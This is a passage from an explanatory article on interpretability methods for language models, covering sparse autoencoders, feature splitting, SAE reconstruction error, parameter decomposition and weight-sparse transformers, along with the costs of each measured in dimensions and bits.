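These results have to be reconciled with feature splitting, a well-known problem in which several atoms for narrower concepts often replace an atom for a broad one as SAEs grow. In a related problem, absorption, the broad atom remains but is inactive on many inputs where it should be active, because the atoms for narrower concepts already include its direction.

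Peng and colleagues explain both with a family of three true atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every input in the family is about a pet that is either a cat or a dog.

| Atoms available for the family | Best choice | Active on each input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with a little cat and dog | 1 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 |

With two atoms, neither is active for all pets, so the broad concept seems to have disappeared. A third atom should restore it if two atoms may be active at once. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their recovery theorem for families like this, which guarantees that the atoms are active on the right inputs but not that their directions are exact. Because "cat" never occurs without "pet", a larger "pet" weight can make up for subtracting some of the "pet" direction from the "cat" atom.

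In the Google model's SAEs, they found this pattern for English words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best atom for "begins with a" was active on words with each of four beginnings.

| Atoms in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 atoms had separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", each with some of the "a" direction mixed in. The largest SAE had separate atoms for these beginnings and a working atom for "a". Atoms for different beginnings also overlapped less as the dictionary grew, with their median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 at 32,768 atoms to 0.008 at 131,072. Mixtures of unrelated meanings seem to separate in a similar way. One atom in the 4,096-atom SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers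 and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a different atom for each.

The larger SAEs had another advantage, because Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active atoms in the two largest and only 32 in the four smallest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same limit of 128, the dip in the table disappeared. The limit on active atoms, rather than dictionary size, therefore seems to be the main reason the atom for "a" stopped working.

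## What do interpretable decompositions of real models cost?

Every trained dictionary puts an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed to match its accuracy and sparsity. The GPT-2 SAE has 33 atoms per neuron, so matching it takes at most 33 times as many dimensions as the layer has, and a better dictionary might need far fewer. The limit applies only to the conditions that the dictionary meets. If some atoms are polysemantic, the dictionary shows how many atoms are enough for a sparse description, but not for one in which each atom must stand for one concept.

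### Dictionaries for a single layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose main block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms. To measure accuracy, they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's output and compared how much this worsened the model's text prediction with how much deleting the neurons worsened it. By this measure, an SAE with 4,096 atoms recovered 79% of what the neurons contribute, and one with 131,072 atoms recovered 94.5%.

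The atoms were much easier to interpret than the neurons when one of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median atom scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Atoms that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens were counted as dead. These made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working atoms. Templeton and colleagues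 call their set of features incomplete.

OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on one layer of GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains a different measure of its accuracy: the share of the original training compute needed to reach the prediction loss the model has with the SAE in place. For GPT-4, that share was 10%.

| Model | Layer width | Atoms | Atoms per neuron | Remaining error |
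|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 25,000 | 33 | 7% of the variance |
| One-layer transformer | 512 | 4,096 | 8 | 21% of the layer's effect on the loss |
| One-layer transformer | 512 | 131,072 | 256 | 5.5% of the layer's effect on the loss |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | 34 million | unknown | up to 35% of the variance |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 16 million | unknown | a loss GPT-4 had reached after 10% of its training compute |

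We can't rank these SAEs by accuracy, because the measures in the last column can give very different impressions of the same error. Vompa's SAEs for Qwen3-4B, for instance, captured almost all of the variance but still made the model's predictions worse. Expressing the error as lost training compute makes it look even larger, because the last small improvements in loss take most of the training. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a loss increase of 0.01 was equivalent to undoing 18% of the training, and an increase of 0.13 to undoing 73%. The GPT-4 figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE misses 90% of what the layer does.

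A good score isn't strong evidence that the atoms are right, either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### What the dictionaries miss

The error of an SAE on one input is the activation vector minus its reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the activations help to predict this error, which they would not if it were pure noise. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted linear predictors to 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on 97,000 others.

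Engels and colleagues first used a weighted sum of the activations to predict the squared length of the SAE's error. Depending on the SAE, this explained between 70% and 95% of the variation from token to token, which they summarize as over 90%. This result concerns only the size of the error, so it doesn't imply that a linear correction could remove 90% of it. Their second predictor estimated the error vector itself and explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, typically about half.

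Missing features would produce both results. Suppose the SAE has no atoms for some features, each either on or off and each with its own perpendicular direction of length one. The error is then the sum of the directions of the missing features that are on, and its squared length is the number of those features. A weighted sum can give this number, and a linear map can pick out the directions.

Engels and colleagues also considered a less interesting explanation. The reconstructions for Gemma 2 were about 10% too short, which alone would make the error point in the same direction as the activation vector. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the activations, so the shortening can't be the whole explanation.

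In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map predicted, remained a roughly constant share of the variance as the number of dictionary atoms grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed sparsity. Only the linear part shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error to see whether the nonlinear part contained undiscovered features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its atoms scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Keeping the original SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with a search method lowered the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost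 unchanged.

Extra atoms generally made an SAE's errors smaller, but larger SAEs still failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small SAE's error on each token, multiplied by a fixed number, was a good predictor of a larger SAE's error on that token.

Engels and colleagues suggest supplementing the sparse atoms with a few directions that can be active on every input, which may remedy the linear part. This would help a reader only if a few were enough, because a full set of such directions, as many as the layer has neurons, could copy the activations.

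### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the network computes them. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation by using a sparse code to predict a block's output from its input. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces whose entries could be positive or negative. A second network estimated which pieces mattered for each token. To make the other pieces dispensable in any combination, the researchers weakened them by varying amounts during training and penalized any change in the model's predictions. They chose some of these amounts at random and used an adversary to choose others that would do as much damage as possible.

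The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972, with an average of 205 needed per token. Each of the 24 matrices has a shorter side of 768, so its rank is at most 768, and an ordinary factorization can reproduce all of them exactly with at most 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces. The interpretable decomposition uses about half as many. It uses only 15 for the matrix that computes attention queries in the second layer.

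The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decomposition is only approximate. When the model ran with only the pieces that mattered for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had first reached after about 12% of its training. An unrestricted factorization with the same loss might use fewer pieces. But the result shows that a sparse description of a network doesn't always need more pieces than the ordinary rank.

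The number of pieces in use also stayed stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with room for between half and four times as many pieces, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, by a slightly different count. Transcoders for the same model used nearly every atom they had at every size. The difference comes from the rule that the decomposition's output must stay correct whichever unneeded pieces are switched on or off. If the method split one piece into many specialized copies, it would mark only one copy as necessary for a given token. The test for this rule would then switch several of the others back on, and their combined output would be wrong.

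Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The decomposition was also fragile. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved when an adversary had more steps to find the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces. It gives the change as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, where zero means no change.

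| Adversary's steps | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to 160 steps or more. The decomposition had a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

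### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret from the start, instead of decomposing it afterwards. Anthropic tried this before turning to SAEs, by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues say they gave up on this approach because the neurons still responded to unrelated things, even when only one could be active at a time.

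They explain this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that feature determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

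This pressure seems to matter less with enough neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and the number that could be active at once. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each neuron, then use the description to guess which texts activated it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

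| Network | Neurons per layer | Most active at once | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

This directly measures the extra dimensions used by the more interpretable network. It had eight times as many neurons at the same loss. Width alone explains little of the improvement, because the dense network with 8,192 neurons scored only slightly better than the one with 1,024.

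Korznikov and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 35 models, in which the loss is proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the relative width and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 at the same loss takes about 2.3 times the width. These models have only five layers and a very simple subject, so the trade-off could be different in a large model.

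In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead of the activity. They trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and called what remained a circuit. On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

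The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the string. Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model omit a closing bracket. It did, and long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

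Extra dimensions help here too. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its loss and its circuits improved. With the width fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the loss worse.

The increase in computation is much larger. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. More complex tasks also produced neurons that mixed several concepts. A possible remedy they mention is widening the models from thousands of neurons to millions, as in the largest SAEs.

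Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

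Even in a small circuit, a single connection may have no simple meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights over a model's normal range of text. They removed a weight, found the places where predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text the language model had not seen.

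| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The story models come from a 2026 follow-up by Drori, which attaches a dense output layer to a sparse core. In both sparse models, a much larger share of weights has a simple rule that passes the test than in the dense ones, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no such rule.

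### A dictionary with a known answer

If an SAE reconstructs a layer poorly, the layer may need more atoms, or training may have failed to find good ones. Usually we can't tell which, but we can in the sparse network of Korznikov and colleagues, because each block's output is exactly a weighted sum of eight fixed vectors, one for each active neuron. An exact dictionary of 8,192 atoms therefore exists, with eight active at a time.

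Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five layers, with exactly these limits. The SAE's normalized squared error was 3.8% and the transcoder's was 1.0%. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest learned atom was 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder, so neither recovered the true dictionary.

The SAE is at a disadvantage because its encoder receives only the block's output and must infer which neurons produced it. The transcoder receives the same input as the block and has the same form, so copying the block's weights would give it zero error. Its remaining error comes entirely from training.

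A poor fit therefore does not establish a lower bound on the number of atoms. Neither does the persistent nonlinear error in Gemma 2, which could come from the way researchers train SAEs. The covering bound applies to activations spread evenly over all directions, and nobody has proved a similar lower bound for the activations of a real language model.

### More variables than numbers

A common objection to SAEs is that a summary should be smaller than what it summarizes, but an SAE replaces a layer's activations with many times as many variables. If each state already has a shorter description, it is hard to see what the SAE simplifies.

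One reply is to count bits instead of variables, as in the earlier comparison for GPT-2. With k of N atoms active and b bits per number, the total for one state is

log₂ C(N, k) + kb, against db for the d original numbers.

With the GPT-2 SAE, encoding one token's activation takes about 1,103 bits, using 65 active atoms and 7 bits per number. Storing the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The dictionary takes another 25,000 × 768 × 7 ≈ 134 million bits, but it is stored only once, so the bits saved exceed its size after about 31,000 tokens.

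This comparison still ignores the SAE's 7% error. If we allow the same error in the original numbers, they need far fewer bits. Information theory shows that ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per number are enough, or about 1,473 bits in total, if we encode many tokens together. If most of the variance lies in relatively few directions, even fewer bits are enough. Rounding the SAE's weights more coarsely would shorten its description too. The savings from this SAE may therefore be small or even zero.

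The sparse network gives a clearer example. Each block's output has 256 numbers, which take 1,792 bits at 7 bits each. Identifying the eight active neurons out of 8,192 takes 89 bits and their activations take another 56, for a total of 145. This description is about twelve times shorter even though it has 32 times as many variables, and it loses no accuracy beyond rounding.

The shortest description in bits is not always the easiest to read. Bricken and colleagues tried to identify their best SAEs with a measure of total information, but the measure didn't track interpretability. SAEs with hundreds of active atoms and small errors could score better than sparser ones that were easier to understand. A reader benefits from considering 65 atoms at a time instead of 768 numbers, whether or not this saves bits.

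A deeper version of the objection is that the atoms may not be the variables the network uses. Suppose a network draws pictures of animals using 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE with thousands of atoms might find one atom for giraffes and another for elephants. Only one would be active at a time, but the network would still draw each animal using the 50 numbers, so a list of animals would be a poor explanation of how it draws.

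A language model, however, deals with many unrelated subjects. If it used 50 variables for each of 1,000 subjects, it would have 50,000 variables, most of them irrelevant to any one text. A large dictionary with few active atoms would then be a natural description. A limit on dictionary size could even help, because an SAE that used thousands of atoms for animals would have fewer left for everything else.

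Bricken and colleagues have some evidence that their atoms reflect the network and not only the text. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result, they found many atoms that responded to single tokens and could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. In the original model, one atom was active mainly on Arabic script, and removing its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. So the model uses the information in that direction, but this test can't show whether Arabic script is one variable in its computation or a combination of several.
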